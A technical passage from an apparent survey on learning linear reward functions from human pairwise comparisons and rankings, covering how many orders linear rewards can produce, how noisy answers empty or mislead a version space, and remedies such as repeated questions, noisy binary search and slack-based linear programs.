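This count works like the one for separate comparisons. The boundaries where two existing paintings tie divide the space of weights into regions, one for each possible ranking. A new painting adds n boundaries, one for each existing painting it could tie with. Each new boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so it passes through Q(n, d − 1) of the old regions and splits each in two. No two new boundaries cross inside an old region, because if the new painting ties with both X and Y, then X and Y tie with each other, which happens only on an old boundary. The n new boundaries therefore add n × Q(n, d − 1) regions.

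With three features, linear rewards can reproduce every order of four options, but their share of the possible orders then falls quickly:

| Options ranked | Orders a linear reward can produce | All orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| 5 | 72 | 120 | 60% |
| 6 | 172 | 720 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,742 | 3,628,800 | 0.05% |

The positions of the options determine which orders are possible, but not how many. Cover compared two arrangements of four options with two features. In one, the options are the corners of a quadrilateral, and suitable weights can put any of them first. In the other, one option lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and no weights can put it first or last. Both arrangements allow 12 of the 24 orders. So if a compromise lies inside the triangle, an expert who likes it best can contradict every linear reward with a single short ranking.

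In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) count the possible orders under a different rule, in which the expert prefers whichever option is closest to an ideal point. The same recurrence applies, with different starting values. For three options and one feature, this rule allows four of the six orders, compared with two for a linear reward. The extra two include b, c, a, the order given by the dispatcher who liked a moderate pace best. For a fixed number of features, the number of possible orders grows only as a power of n, so nearly all orders of a long list are impossible under this rule too.

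The formula for independent comparisons doesn't apply to the pairs in a ranking, because those pairs all come from the same feature vectors. A ranking of ten options contains 45 pairs, but the nine adjacent pairs imply the other 36, which rules out the cyclic answers that independent coin flips would sometimes produce. With three features, a random ranking of ten options can be satisfied about 5 times in 10,000, whereas 45 answers chosen by independent coin flips can be satisfied about 6 times in 100 billion. Jamieson and Nowak give the dependence between pairs as the reason that many standard analyses don't carry over to rankings.

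Counting only the nine adjacent pairs instead overestimates how often a random ranking of ten options can be satisfied. Nine independent coin flips would have a solution 14% of the time, about 300 times as often as a random ranking. Adjacent pairs conflict more often than independent ones because each option in the middle of the list loses to the option above it and beats the one below. If B has an unusually high value on some feature, its loss to A suggests that the expert dislikes the feature, while its win over C suggests the opposite.

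### Experts who are mostly right

Real experts do better than coin flips, which makes a solution more likely. A result in *A continuous analogue of the Upper Bound Theorem* (Wagner and Welzl, 2001) implies that if the learner draws its questions independently from a continuous distribution, the probability of a solution is never lower than the coin-flip formula gives. The two are equal only if every possible list of weights would get exactly half of the answers right on average.

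The result doesn't depend on why the expert answers as they do. It applies to an expert who makes mistakes, has cyclic preferences or cares about something the features leave out, as long as the answer to one question doesn't depend on the others. With up to 2d comparisons of this kind, the version space is therefore at least as likely to stay non-empty as to become empty.

With two features, the exact probability is easy to work out. The boundaries of m comparisons are m lines through the origin, which divide the plane into 2m sectors. The true weights lie in one sector, where every answer is correct. Crossing a line into the next sector reverses one answer, crossing another reverses a second, and so on. Going round in either direction eventually leads to the opposite sector, where every answer is wrong. So for any number of errors k between 1 and m − 1, exactly two sets of k wrong answers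 have a solution, one for each direction. If each answer is wrong with probability e, the probability of a solution is

(1 − e)^m + e^m + 2 × [the sum of (1 − e)^(m−k) × e^k for k from 1 to m − 1].

Kuchelmeister derives the same formula from a more general theorem. With ten comparisons and a 10% error rate, the formula gives a 44% chance that some weights fit all the answers, compared with 2% if the answers were coin flips. All ten answers are correct 35% of the time. Another 9% of the time, at least one answer is wrong but some weights still fit them all. About one in five nonempty version spaces therefore excludes the true reward.

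That proportion stays almost exactly one in five however many comparisons the learner makes. Further questions make the version space more likely to become empty, but they don't make one that stays non-empty any more trustworthy. The undetected errors are on the questions whose boundaries lie closest to the true weights, where the expert is nearly indifferent.

With more features, the available results are mostly bounds. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) proves one that holds for any distribution of questions and any pattern of errors, if the answers are independent. Suppose there are d features and m comparisons, and every list of weights gets at least a share 3d/m of the answers wrong on average. Then the probability that some list fits every answer is below 2^−d. With ten features and 20% errors, the bound applies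 from 150 comparisons, and the probability is then below 1 in 1,000. A learner can also use this as a test, because if some reward still fits after 150 random comparisons, the expert's error rate relative to the best linear reward is probably under 20%.

This bound on the probability of a solution never falls below 2^−d, even with thousands of comparisons. Kuchelmeister gives a bound that keeps falling as the number of comparisons grows. It assumes that features are normally distributed and that errors are equally likely on every question. With ten features, 20% errors and 200 comparisons, it puts the probability of a solution below 1 in 10,000.

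Both are guarantees, so they give the point where a conflict is nearly certain, not where it first becomes likely. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) locates the point where a conflict goes from unlikely to likely in problems with many features and many answers. It assumes normally distributed features and answers that follow a logistic model, in which a larger reward difference makes people more likely to choose the better option. The paper studies when logistic regression, a standard way to fit such a model, has a finite best fit, which happens exactly when no weights fit every answer.

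Candès and Sur proved that whether a solution exists depends on d/m, the number of features per comparison. The probability that one exists approaches 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. For coin flips the threshold is 1/2, which matches the turning point at m = 2d. The threshold falls towards zero as the expert's answers depend more strongly on the true reward, so it takes more comparisons per feature before a conflict is likely.

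One of their cases, translated into comparisons, has an expert who ignores the features and picks the left-hand option 90% of the time, and a learner that can also weigh position. The threshold is then 0.255, or about 3.9 comparisons per feature. In simulations with 4,000 answers, a solution existed in every run with fewer than about 3.6 comparisons per feature, and in none with more than about 4.2. The bound from Hayakawa and colleagues would apply to the same 10% error rate only from 30 comparisons per feature, so it is valid but far above the point where solutions disappear.

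### More flexible reward functions

All these numbers depend on d, the number of features, so a learner with more features can fit a larger number of arbitrary answers. Twelve independent coin-flip answers can all be satisfied 27% of the time with five features and 99% of the time with ten. Extra features can repair a hypothesis class that is too small, but they also make an expert's mistakes harder to notice.

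Additional features can be computed from the original ones. Cover shows that the same count applies to the longer list, provided that the transformed options are in general position. For example, three features, their three squares and their three pairwise products make nine features. With ten options, this expansion increases the number of orders a linear reward can produce from 1,742 to all 3,628,800.

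In the most flexible case, the learner can give every option its own score. Then only a cycle can make the version space empty, and one full ranking never contains a cycle. Nasipuri and colleagues note that their per-option slack could reproduce any ranking even with every feature weight set to zero, so they keep the total slack as small as possible. A neural network large enough to memorise its training data has much the same flexibility on the options it has seen.

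How often a cycle can appear depends on which pairs the expert compares. If a data set contains thousands of prompts, each with two answers that an annotator compared once, every option appears in only one comparison, so the data can't contain a cycle even if every annotator answered at random. Comparing every pair within a small set of options is much more likely to expose random answers. Five options make ten pairs, and of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, only 120 contain no cycle. Random answers would therefore contain a cycle 88% of the time, and no assignment of scores could then fit all ten.

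### A solution can exclude the true reward

Suppose a learner with ten features asks a human for ten independent comparisons, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. Some reward function always fits all ten answers, because there are no more comparisons than features. But the true reward fits them only if all ten are correct, which has probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, there are still reward functions that fit every answer, but each of them ranks at least one of the ten pairs incorrectly.

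Doubling the number of comparisons to 20 doesn't help much. All the answers are then correct only 12% of the time, but by Wagner and Welzl's result a solution still exists at least half the time. At least three quarters of the surviving version spaces therefore exclude the true reward, compared with one fifth when there were two features, so the same error rate is much harder to notice with ten features.

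The learner can detect a wrong answer only by asking a question whose answer its version space already determines. Shi and Knox's method never asks such questions, so the answers it receives never conflict. Shi and Knox list this as a benefit, since the designer never has to decide which answers to discard, but it also means that the method can never detect a wrong answer.

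## What one wrong answer does to a learner that discards reward functions

A learner that asks only questions its version space leaves open can converge on the wrong reward function. In the courier example with a true θ of 0.3, the learner starts with every value from 0 to 1 and searches by bisection, setting the dial t to the middle of the remaining interval for each question. On the first question, at t = 0.5, the dispatcher should pick B but picks A by mistake. Every later answer is correct.

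| Question | Dial setting t | Answer | Remaining values of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A (wrong) | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | B | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | B | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | B | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 11 | 0.5005 | B | 0.5 to 0.5005 |

The later answers put θ below 0.75, then below 0.625, and so on. These answers are all correct for θ = 0.3, but they also fit values just above 0.5, so none of them conflicts with the first answer. After eleven questions the remaining interval is about a two-thousandth wide, and every value in it is too high by at least 0.2. The learner will choose A at every dial setting up to 0.5, while the dispatcher wants B from 0.3 upwards.

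A learner that also asks about t = 0.4 finds the problem at once. The dispatcher prefers B there, which requires θ < 0.4, and no value is both below 0.4 and above 0.5. The version space is empty, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong, and asking both questions again will probably show which. Bisection never asks about t = 0.4 because all the values above 0.5 predict the same answer, which makes the question appear uninformative.

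Early mistakes do the most harm. If the dispatcher answers correctly, the first three dial settings are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375. A mistake at any of them keeps the learner on the wrong side of that setting, at least 0.05 from the true value, however many questions follow. With a 10% error rate, at least one of these three answers is wrong 27% of the time. By the sixth question the dial is at 0.297, and a mistake there leaves an error of only 0.003.

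### Why later answers cannot reveal the mistake

A pair is contested if some surviving reward functions prefer A and others prefer B. Some of these functions survive whichever answer the expert gives, as in Shi and Knox's method, so a learner that asks only about contested pairs never empties its version space. This holds for any hypothesis class and any expert. Even coin-flip answers never conflict when every question is about a contested pair, whereas they usually conflict after more than 2d comparisons when the questions are chosen at random.

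The learner can't detect a wrong answer because its search is so efficient. As *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) explains, a learner that can ask any yes-or-no question can find the right one of N candidates with log₂ N questions, by halving the set each time. With 1,024 candidates, that takes ten questions. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and each set leads to a different candidate, so no set is left over to reveal an error. Codes for sending messages over unreliable lines avoid this by leaving most possible strings unused, so an error usually produces a string that nobody would have sent.

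The bisecting learner's one clue is the run of B answers. If θ were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, ten in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. But a learner that only discards candidates doesn't record how improbable the answers were, and a true value just above 0.5 would produce the same run.

### EARS

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a learner of this kind, called EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification). Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a small set of features and estimate the range of each feature's total. EARS then invents options to compare by drawing feature totals at random from those ranges. No robot or simulator has to produce these "imagined trajectories", so the learner can ask an almost unlimited number of questions.

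When EARS assumes that answers contain no noise, it finds the weights with a linear program:

- The preferred option in each pair must score at least ε higher than the other, with ε set to 0.0001.
- Two options that the labeller calls equal must score the same.
- Every weight must lie between −1 and 1.

Any weights that meet these conditions are acceptable. To choose the next question, EARS draws candidate pairs and picks the contested one on which the surviving reward functions differ most, measured as the largest value of w · (a − b) minus the smallest. The two options may differ in at most two features, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect to make them easier to compare. Each question therefore compares one weight with another, much like the courier's dial.

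The margin ε slightly weakens the guarantee that some reward function survives. In the courier example, A's reward minus B's is θ − t, so an answer of A requires θ ≥ t + 0.0001, and B requires θ ≤ t − 0.0001. Each question now removes a little more than half of the interval. Once the interval is narrower than 0.0002, a question at its midpoint still divides the remaining values of θ, but either answer leaves no solution. Bisection reaches this point at the thirteenth answer whether or not the first one was wrong. An empty program at that stage shows only that the learner has reached the limit of its precision. EARS usually takes longer to reach this limit, because feature totals can run into the thousands, which makes a margin of 0.0001 relatively smaller.

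EARS can also produce a real contradiction by accident, because it queries the pair with the largest gap even when all the remaining reward functions rank each candidate pair the same way. An answer that goes against that ranking leaves the program without a solution, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two alternative true rewards. The researchers scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 recorded runs matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the true reward in the highway task was average speed, EARS scored 0.90 both with 1,000 noiseless answers and with 2,000 noisy ones, which it fitted with a Bradley-Terry model instead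 of the linear program. A reward function that a language model wrote directly from a detailed description scored 1.00.

EARS did much better than writing the reward function directly on some harder rewards. In one test, a language model answered the comparisons using a description that a careful person might write. EARS scored 0.85 on the insulin reward that put the patient's health first, while a reward function written directly from the same description scored 0.27. But on the traffic reward that balanced speed against safety and comfort, EARS scored close to 0, and direct writing again scored 0.27.

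In the experiments where the true reward supplied the answers, the linear program received only noiseless answers, while the Bradley-Terry learner received the noisy ones. Those experiments therefore don't show how much a wrong answer harms the linear program. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that assuming noiseless answers suits language models, since the Bradley-Terry model was developed to describe people. But a language model can also misread a description, and the linear program would treat the resulting answer as certain.

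### Asking the same question again

The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and keep the majority answer. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a learner that asks ten bisection questions once each gets ten correct answers 35% of the time. Taking the best of three raises this to 75%, and the best of five raises it to 92%. The best of five takes up to 50 questions instead of ten, although the learner can stop repeating a question as soon as one option has three votes.

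These figures assume that the errors are independent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran each comparison through their language model three times and kept the majority answer, which removes some random variation. But if the model misinterprets the description, it will probably give the same wrong answer all three times. People may also repeat a mistake because they remember their earlier answer.

Assuming a fixed error rate is also optimistic, because experts make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, and bisection keeps moving towards such pairs. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) allows for this when the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in the courier example but with any number of features. The learner bisects along one direction at a time and repeats every question. If one option wins clearly, the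 learner discards the weights that favour the other. If neither does, the true weights are probably near the boundary, so the learner stops searching in that direction.

The number of repeats needed rises steeply with precision. Suppose the learner wants to locate the weights to within a distance d, and let p be the probability of a correct answer when the true weights are d from the boundary. The number of repeats grows as 1/(p − ½)². In the Bradley-Terry model, p − ½ is roughly proportional to d when d is small, so making d ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many repeats. Without noise, it would take only three or four more questions in each direction.

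### Asking questions that seem settled

The learner can instead ask some questions about pairs whose ranking its version space already determines. In the courier example, such a question exposes the first mistake only if its dial setting t is between 0.3 and 0.5. At t = 0.2, the dispatcher correctly picks A, which is also the answer that a θ just above 0.5 predicts.

A dial setting picked at random has a 20% chance of landing between 0.3 and 0.5, and the learner would choose wrongly on the same share of dial questions. Random checks are therefore most likely to catch the mistakes that matter most. Ten random checks, answered correctly, would expose this mistake 89% of the time. They would probably miss a mistake by a dispatcher whose true value was 0.49, but that mistake would hardly affect the courier's behaviour.

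Checking adds ten questions here, far fewer than asking every question five times would, but it only detects errors. The learner still has to repeat the conflicting questions to find out which answer was wrong, and may have to do so even when the only mistake was in a check. With a 10% error rate, at least one of ten checks gets a wrong answer 65% of the time. Checking early makes sense because any bisection after a mistake divides an interval that doesn't contain the true value.

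### Noisy binary search

Generalized binary search extends bisection to any finite set of candidates by asking whichever question divides the survivors most evenly. Golovin and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, report that it is close to optimal when answers are free of noise but can perform very poorly when they aren't. Nowak, in *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*, repairs it by lowering a candidate's weight after a conflicting answer instead of discarding it. The steps are:

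1. Give every candidate the same weight.
2. Ask a question on which the candidates, counted by weight, are as evenly divided as possible.
3. Multiply the weight of each candidate that agrees with the answer by 1 − β, and the weight of each one that disagrees by β. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The number β must be less than one half but higher than the expert's error rate on every question. With β = 0.2, the dispatcher's first mistake leaves 20% of the weight on values below 0.5. The next two questions are at t = 0.69 and t = 0.57. The dispatcher correctly answers B to both, which raises that weight to 51%. The fourth question is at t = 0.49, in the half that plain bisection permanently discards after the first mistake. The dispatcher picks B again, and the fifth question is at t = 0.31, very close to the true value.

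Once a single candidate holds most of the weight, the answer to nearly every question becomes predictable. Nowak's full method then chooses at random between two neighbouring kinds of question, where only one candidate's answer changes from one kind to the other. The method can guarantee that the probability of ending on the wrong candidate falls exponentially with the number of questions. The number of questions it needs grows in proportion to log N, compared with log N × log log N for a method that repeats every question.

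That advantage appears only with very many candidates. With 1,000 candidates, 10% errors and β = 0.2, Nowak's bound gives about 120 questions for 99% confidence, whereas asking each of ten bisection questions nine times reaches the same confidence with 90. The bound is probably far too cautious in this case. Ben Or and Hassidim prove in *The Bayesian Learner is Optimal for Noisy Binary Search* that a similar search comes very close to the theoretical minimum when every comparison has the same error rate. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, so the minimum for 1,000 candidates is around 19 questions.

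*Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* notes that research on noisy bisection has typically assumed the same error rate for every question. Nowak lets the rate vary between questions, but assumes that it stays below a fixed limit under 50% and that repeated answers are independent. An expert who is almost indifferent between two options may have an error rate above any such limit.

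Nowak's guarantee also requires that the learner can get from any kind of question to any other in steps that each change only one candidate reward function's answer. Linear reward functions meet this condition, but very flexible classes may not. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes adapted the method to demonstrations by having the learner pick a situation and ask the expert what to do. They point out that the condition fails if every possible policy is optimal under some reward function in the class. The learner then has to ask about every situation, because an answer about one reveals nothing about the others.

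For cases where none of the candidates is right, Nowak describes a version that splits its questions into thirds. The learner uses the first third for noisy binary search, which produces one candidate. The second third are drawn at random, and the learner picks the candidate that gets the fewest of them wrong. It uses the last third to compare these two candidates on questions where they disagree, and keeps the one that does better. On average, the final error rate is at most √(3/n) above that of the better of the two, where n is the total number of questions. With 300 questions, that is 10 percentage points.

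### A budget for inconsistency

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) keeps a version space but relaxes its constraints. The method is meant for decisions such as allocating scarce housing to homeless people, where an official may be willing to answer only about ten questions. If the official prefers A to B, the weights must satisfy w · (a − b) > −s, where s is an allowance for that answer. The allowances are nonnegative and sum to at most a budget Γ.

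In the courier example, the true value needs an allowance of 0.2 to survive the wrong answer at t = 0.5. If Γ = 0.25, it survives, and after all eleven answers in the table the version space runs from 0.25 to about 0.54, instead of 0.5 to 0.5005. Dial settings such as 0.4 are contested again, so the learner has a reason to ask about them, and a few correct answers there will use up the allowance for values near 0.5. If Γ = 0.1, the first answer rules out everything below 0.4, including the true value.

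The method assumes that experts make mistakes only when the options are close in reward, and it limits the total size of those mistakes. Vayanos and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Bertsimas and O'Hair, who limited the number of wrong answers. A limit on the number would allow one enormous mistake, such as pressing the wrong button, but Vayanos and colleagues consider such mistakes too unlikely to need allowing for.

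They suggest setting the budget Γ from an estimate of how much the expert's valuations fluctuate, which makes it grow with the square root of the number of questions. Their formula adds up random fluctuations, which partly cancel, but allowances can't cancel because none is negative. If an expert makes mistakes at a steady rate, the total allowance needed grows in proportion to the number of questions and will eventually exceed the budget. This matters little for ten questions but could matter for a thousand. Even with a budget, the version space can become empty, which at least shows that the errors were larger than expected.

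The budget doesn't require extra questions, but the learner knows less after each answer. Vayanos and colleagues forbid asking the same question twice, because they judge each set of questions by its worst possible outcome, and a repeat can't improve that. In simulations with 50 artificial users, they measured the value that each method could guarantee for its recommendation, on a scale where 0 is the guarantee before any questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the user's preferences. After ten questions, the worst result among the users averaged 0.91 for their method and 0.54 or less for the five alternatives. Their method also chose questions specifically to improve this guarantee, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of the budget alone. A method that updates probabilities did slightly better on how highly the simulated users actually ranked the recommended option, with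 an average rank of 4.0 after ten questions, compared with 4.3 for theirs.

### When it makes sense to assume no noise

When every answer is correct, Ge and colleagues' learner finds the weights of d features to within a distance ε, using a number of questions that grows only as d log(√d/ε). For ten features and a distance of 0.01, eight halvings in each of nine directions are enough, or 72 questions. The guarantee applies to the weights themselves and has no probability of failure.

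For this to work, the learner has to choose the questions. Ge and colleagues prove that when it must accept whatever pairs it is given, even unlimited noiseless answers may not identify the weights. For example, if one option in every pair is better on every feature, the expert's choice is the same for all non-negative weights.

The computation is also simpler, because a linear program handles continuous feature weights directly and doesn't need an estimate of the error rate. Nowak's method has to keep a weight for every candidate reward function. With ten features, and 100 possible values for each of the nine feature weights that can vary freely, there would be 10¹⁸ candidates.

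Whether 72 questions are few enough depends on how often the expert is wrong. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, there is a 93% chance that all 72 are correct. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to 48%. Ten random checks would add about 14% to the number of questions. At the lower error rate, there is only a 1% chance that any of the ten check answers would be wrong, so the checks would rarely raise a false alarm.

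## Finding a reward function when none satisfies every ranking

When no reward function in the hypothesis class fits every comparison, the learner has four options. It can choose the function that violates the fewest comparisons, or the one with the smallest total violation. It can enlarge the class until some function in it fits them all. Or it can ask the expert which answers to change.

Minimizing the number of violations can give a different reward function from minimizing their total size. Suppose the courier's dispatcher, whose true θ is 0.3, correctly answers dial questions at t = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, then picks A by mistake at t = 0.6. The correct answers put θ between 0.2 and 0.4, but the mistaken one requires θ > 0.6. Every value between 0.2 and 0.4 violates only the mistaken answer, so a learner that minimizes the number of violations chooses from the same range as it would without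 the mistake.

A learner that minimizes the total size of its errors adds up how far θ lies on the wrong side of each dial setting. At θ = 0.3 the total is 0.3, all of it from the mistake. Raising θ to 0.4 lowers the total to 0.2. Between 0.4 and 0.5 the total stays at 0.2, because each step towards 0.6 is also a step away from the correct answer at 0.4. The learner therefore picks a value from 0.4 to 0.5, which is too high. Another correct answer at t = 0.35 would lower that range to 0.35–0.4, so the mistake distorts the estimate less as correct answers accumulate near the true value.

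As with a budget for inconsistency, counting the violated rankings suits mistakes that are rare but large. Adding up the sizes of the violations suits small mistakes and is much easier to compute.

### The smallest total violation

Take again the options a, b and c, whose single feature is worth 0, 1 and 2, and the order b, c, a, which no weight can produce. Nasipuri and colleagues repair such orders by adding slack to each option's linear reward. The three scores become s_a, w + s_b and 2w + s_c. A linear program then minimizes the total slack, |s_a| + |s_b| + |s_c|, subject to two conditions:

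b over c: (w + s_b) − (2w + s_c) ≥ η
c over a: (2w + s_c) − s_a ≥ η

The margin η is a positive number the learner fixes in advance. Without it, a weight of zero would give all three options the same score and meet both conditions with no slack. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) face the same problem in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* when they turn demonstrations and comparisons into linear constraints, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. One remedy they suggest is to choose, from the rewards that fit, the one that most favours the expert's policy over a poor policy, such as acting at random.

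To find the smallest total slack, double the condition for b over c and add the condition for c over a. The weight cancels, leaving

2s_b − s_c − s_a ≥ 3η.

The left side can't exceed twice the total slack, so the total is at least 1.5η. The total reaches this minimum when b has a slack of 1.5η and the other options have none. The condition for b over c then requires w ≤ η/2, and the condition for c over a requires w ≥ η/2, so w = η/2. The final scores are 2η for b, η for c and 0 for a.

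Because the total is proportional to η, its size alone doesn't show how badly a linear reward fits. It is more informative to compare it with the slack needed when all the weights are zero. The learner can then space the scores η apart on either side of zero, which for n options takes a total of η × ⌊n²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a, b and c that is 2η, and the best weight reduces it by only a quarter. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases where the options' features are so close together that the weights can never reduce the total by more than half. They point out that the total stays below a constant if η shrinks in proportion to 1/n², but shrinking η only changes the unit of measurement.

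The program may need slack even when a linear reward fits every ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues keep each weight between −1 and 1, so two options that differ by 0.5 in their only feature can differ by at most 0.5 in reward. With η = 1, the program has to add slack to a preference between them. The infeasibility test with multipliers doesn't depend on η, so it is a safer check for whether a linear reward exists.

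Slack on the options can't fix a cycle, because no scores fit one. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore remove cycles before running the program. They take the majority preference on each pair, sort the options by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drop every majority preference that contradicts this order. If there are no ties, this never drops a unanimous preference. When everyone prefers a to b, a beats b and every option that b beats, so a has fewer losses and comes earlier.

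### Weights that work on new options

The learner has no slack for an option it hasn't seen, so only the weights help to rank new options. The weights that need the least slack can rank options poorly. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, four options have a single feature worth −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the expert ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. With η = 1, the smallest total slack is 3.03, at a weight of about −0.016. That weight gets four of the six pairs wrong. Any positive weight gets only two wrong, but needs a total slack of more than 4. The option at 60 dominates the total because even a tiny weight changes its reward a lot.

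Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for errors by the linear part. The shortfall of a comparison is the amount by which w · (a − b) falls below η, or zero if it doesn't. The new program minimizes the total slack plus λ times the total shortfall, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on the weights. They report that λ = 30 gives a positive weight in the example with four options, but this depends on which pairs carry the penalty. If only the three adjacent pairs do, λ = 30 is exactly where a positive weight gives the same objective value as the negative one. If all six pairs do, the negative weight has a total shortfall of 5.1 and every positive weight has more than 6, so no value of λ would make the program choose a positive weight.

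Raising λ usually increases the total slack, up to a limit of (η + Δ√d) × ⌊n²/4⌋, where Δ is the largest distance between the feature lists of two compared options. In a simulation with 25 options and ten features, the total shortfall fell steadily as λ rose. The number of violations also tended to fall, though not at every step, because the program doesn't count violations directly.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on the rankings by groups of five people described earlier, from the Habermas Machine Deliberation data. The table compares the fitted weights with a linear reward fitted by the Bradley-Terry model. It shows how often each reversed a majority preference in samples of 500 questions, and how often each reversed a preference that all five people shared.

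| Features | All preferences: Bradley-Terry | All preferences: slack and penalty | Unanimous: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous: slack and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a "16.12%" reduction in violations, which is the percentage-point difference between 17.51% and 1.39%. The relative reduction is 92%. But this large improvement appears only with all 768 features, where fitting is easiest. With fewer features, the advantage shrinks, and the Bradley-Terry fit does better on the preferences that everyone shared. The Bradley-Terry optimizer also stopped after at most 100 steps, so part of the gap may come from an incomplete fit. All these figures come from the questions used for fitting, so they don't show which method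 would predict new rankings better.

### Why the fewest violations are hard to find

The total shortfall is a convex function of the weights, so a learner can reach the minimum by repeatedly adjusting the weights in a direction that reduces it. The number of violations is not convex. It changes only when the weights cross a boundary, so a small adjustment usually doesn't show the learner which direction to search in.

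With two features and m comparisons, the learner can check all 2m sectors of the plane. With ten features and 200 comparisons, the boundaries divide the space of weights into more than 2 × 10¹⁵ regions. Nasipuri and colleagues write the problem as an integer program, with a variable for each comparison that equals 1 if the weights violate it and 0 otherwise. They prove that raising λ in this version never increases the number of violations, and that a large enough λ gives the fewest possible. But no known method solves such programs efficiently in general, so they use the shortfall instead.

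The problem itself is difficult. Finding the half-space that agrees with the most answers is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of effort. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved that even if some half-space agrees with 99% of the answers, finding one that agrees with 51% is NP-hard in the worst case.

Approximation works much better when the learner gives each option its own score and ignores features. The task is then to find the order that disagrees with the fewest of the expert's pairwise answers. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem, after the set of preferences ("arcs") that must be removed to break every cycle. It is also NP-hard, but when the expert has compared every pair, sorting the options by their number of losses gives at most five times the minimum number of disagreements. If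 the best order of 100 options violates 100 of the 4,950 answers, this method violates at most 500. Kenyon and Schudy found an algorithm that gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum for any positive ε, though its running time grows steeply as ε shrinks.

### Ordering options with fewer questions

Kenyon and Schudy's algorithm may need the answer for every pair. Ailon, in *Active Learning Ranking from Pairwise Preferences with Almost Optimal Query Complexity*, adapts it to a learner that pays for each answer. The expert's answers can contain any mixture of errors and cycles, but asking the same question twice always gives the same answer. The method works in four steps:

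1. Build a rough order by picking an option at random, asking how every other option compares with it, and repeating this within the better group and the worse group. This takes about n log n questions.
2. Use a random sample of pairs to estimate how often the order disagrees with the expert. If it disagrees on a sizeable share, or the list is very short, stop here.
3. Look for single options that would cause fewer disagreements in another position. To test a move, ask about a random sample of the options that it would pass.
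4. Cut the list in two somewhere in the middle third, and go back to step 2 for each part.

A random sample of pairs from the whole list would not be enough, because its error grows with the total number of pairs and far exceeds the few disagreements of a nearly consistent expert. Ailon's method uses such sampling only in the parts of the list where the answers are chaotic. Even the best order violates many answers there, so a small sampling error makes little relative difference.

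The expected number of questions grows in proportion to n × (log n)⁵ / ε⁶, compared with n(n − 1)/2 for asking about every pair. This means far fewer questions when the list is very long. But if the constant in Ailon's formula were 1 and ε were 1, the formula would fall below the number of pairs only at about a million options, which is more than any human expert will order by hand. The method also uses no features of the options, so placing a new one in the order takes more questions.

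### Coming close to the best member of the class

If no reward function fits every answer, a learner can still aim to do nearly as well as the best one available. A class is agnostically learnable if, for any accuracy ε and any failure probability δ, there is a number of random examples that lets the learner find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose expected error is at most ε above that of the best member of the class. The same number must work for every possible source of examples, including experts with cyclic preferences.

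An agnostic learner's error guarantee is relative to the best reward function in its class. If the best linear reward gets 30% of the expert's comparisons wrong, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.05 may get 35% wrong.

Without realizability, the learner also needs many more comparisons. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate reward functions, and the learner wants to be 99% sure of coming within 5 percentage points of the best. If one candidate is always right, the learner can discard every candidate that makes a mistake. A candidate with an error rate above 5% survives m random comparisons with probability below 0.95^m, so 225 comparisons are enough to remove all such candidates with 99% confidence. If no candidate is always right, the learner has to estimate each one's error rate to within 2.5 points and pick the lowest. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for this, about 9,800 comparisons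 are enough.

When there are infinitely many candidates, the size of the class is no longer a useful measure. Learning theory instead uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of questions for which the class can produce every possible set of answers. For comparisons under a linear reward, it is d, the number of features. Because the class can't produce every set of answers to more than d questions, the error rate on a large random sample is a reliable estimate of the error rate on new questions.

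*On the Learnability of Multilabel Ranking* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) proves that linear rankings are agnostically learnable. The learner ranks a fixed list of k labels for each input, such as the topics of a document. A linear ranking sorts the labels by a weighted sum of the input's features, with separate weights for each label. The proof breaks each ranking into yes-or-no questions such as "is label i among the top j?" A class of rankings is learnable exactly when the class of answers to each question is learnable. For linear rankings with d features, each of these classes of answers has a VC dimension of at most about k × d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so all of them are learnable.

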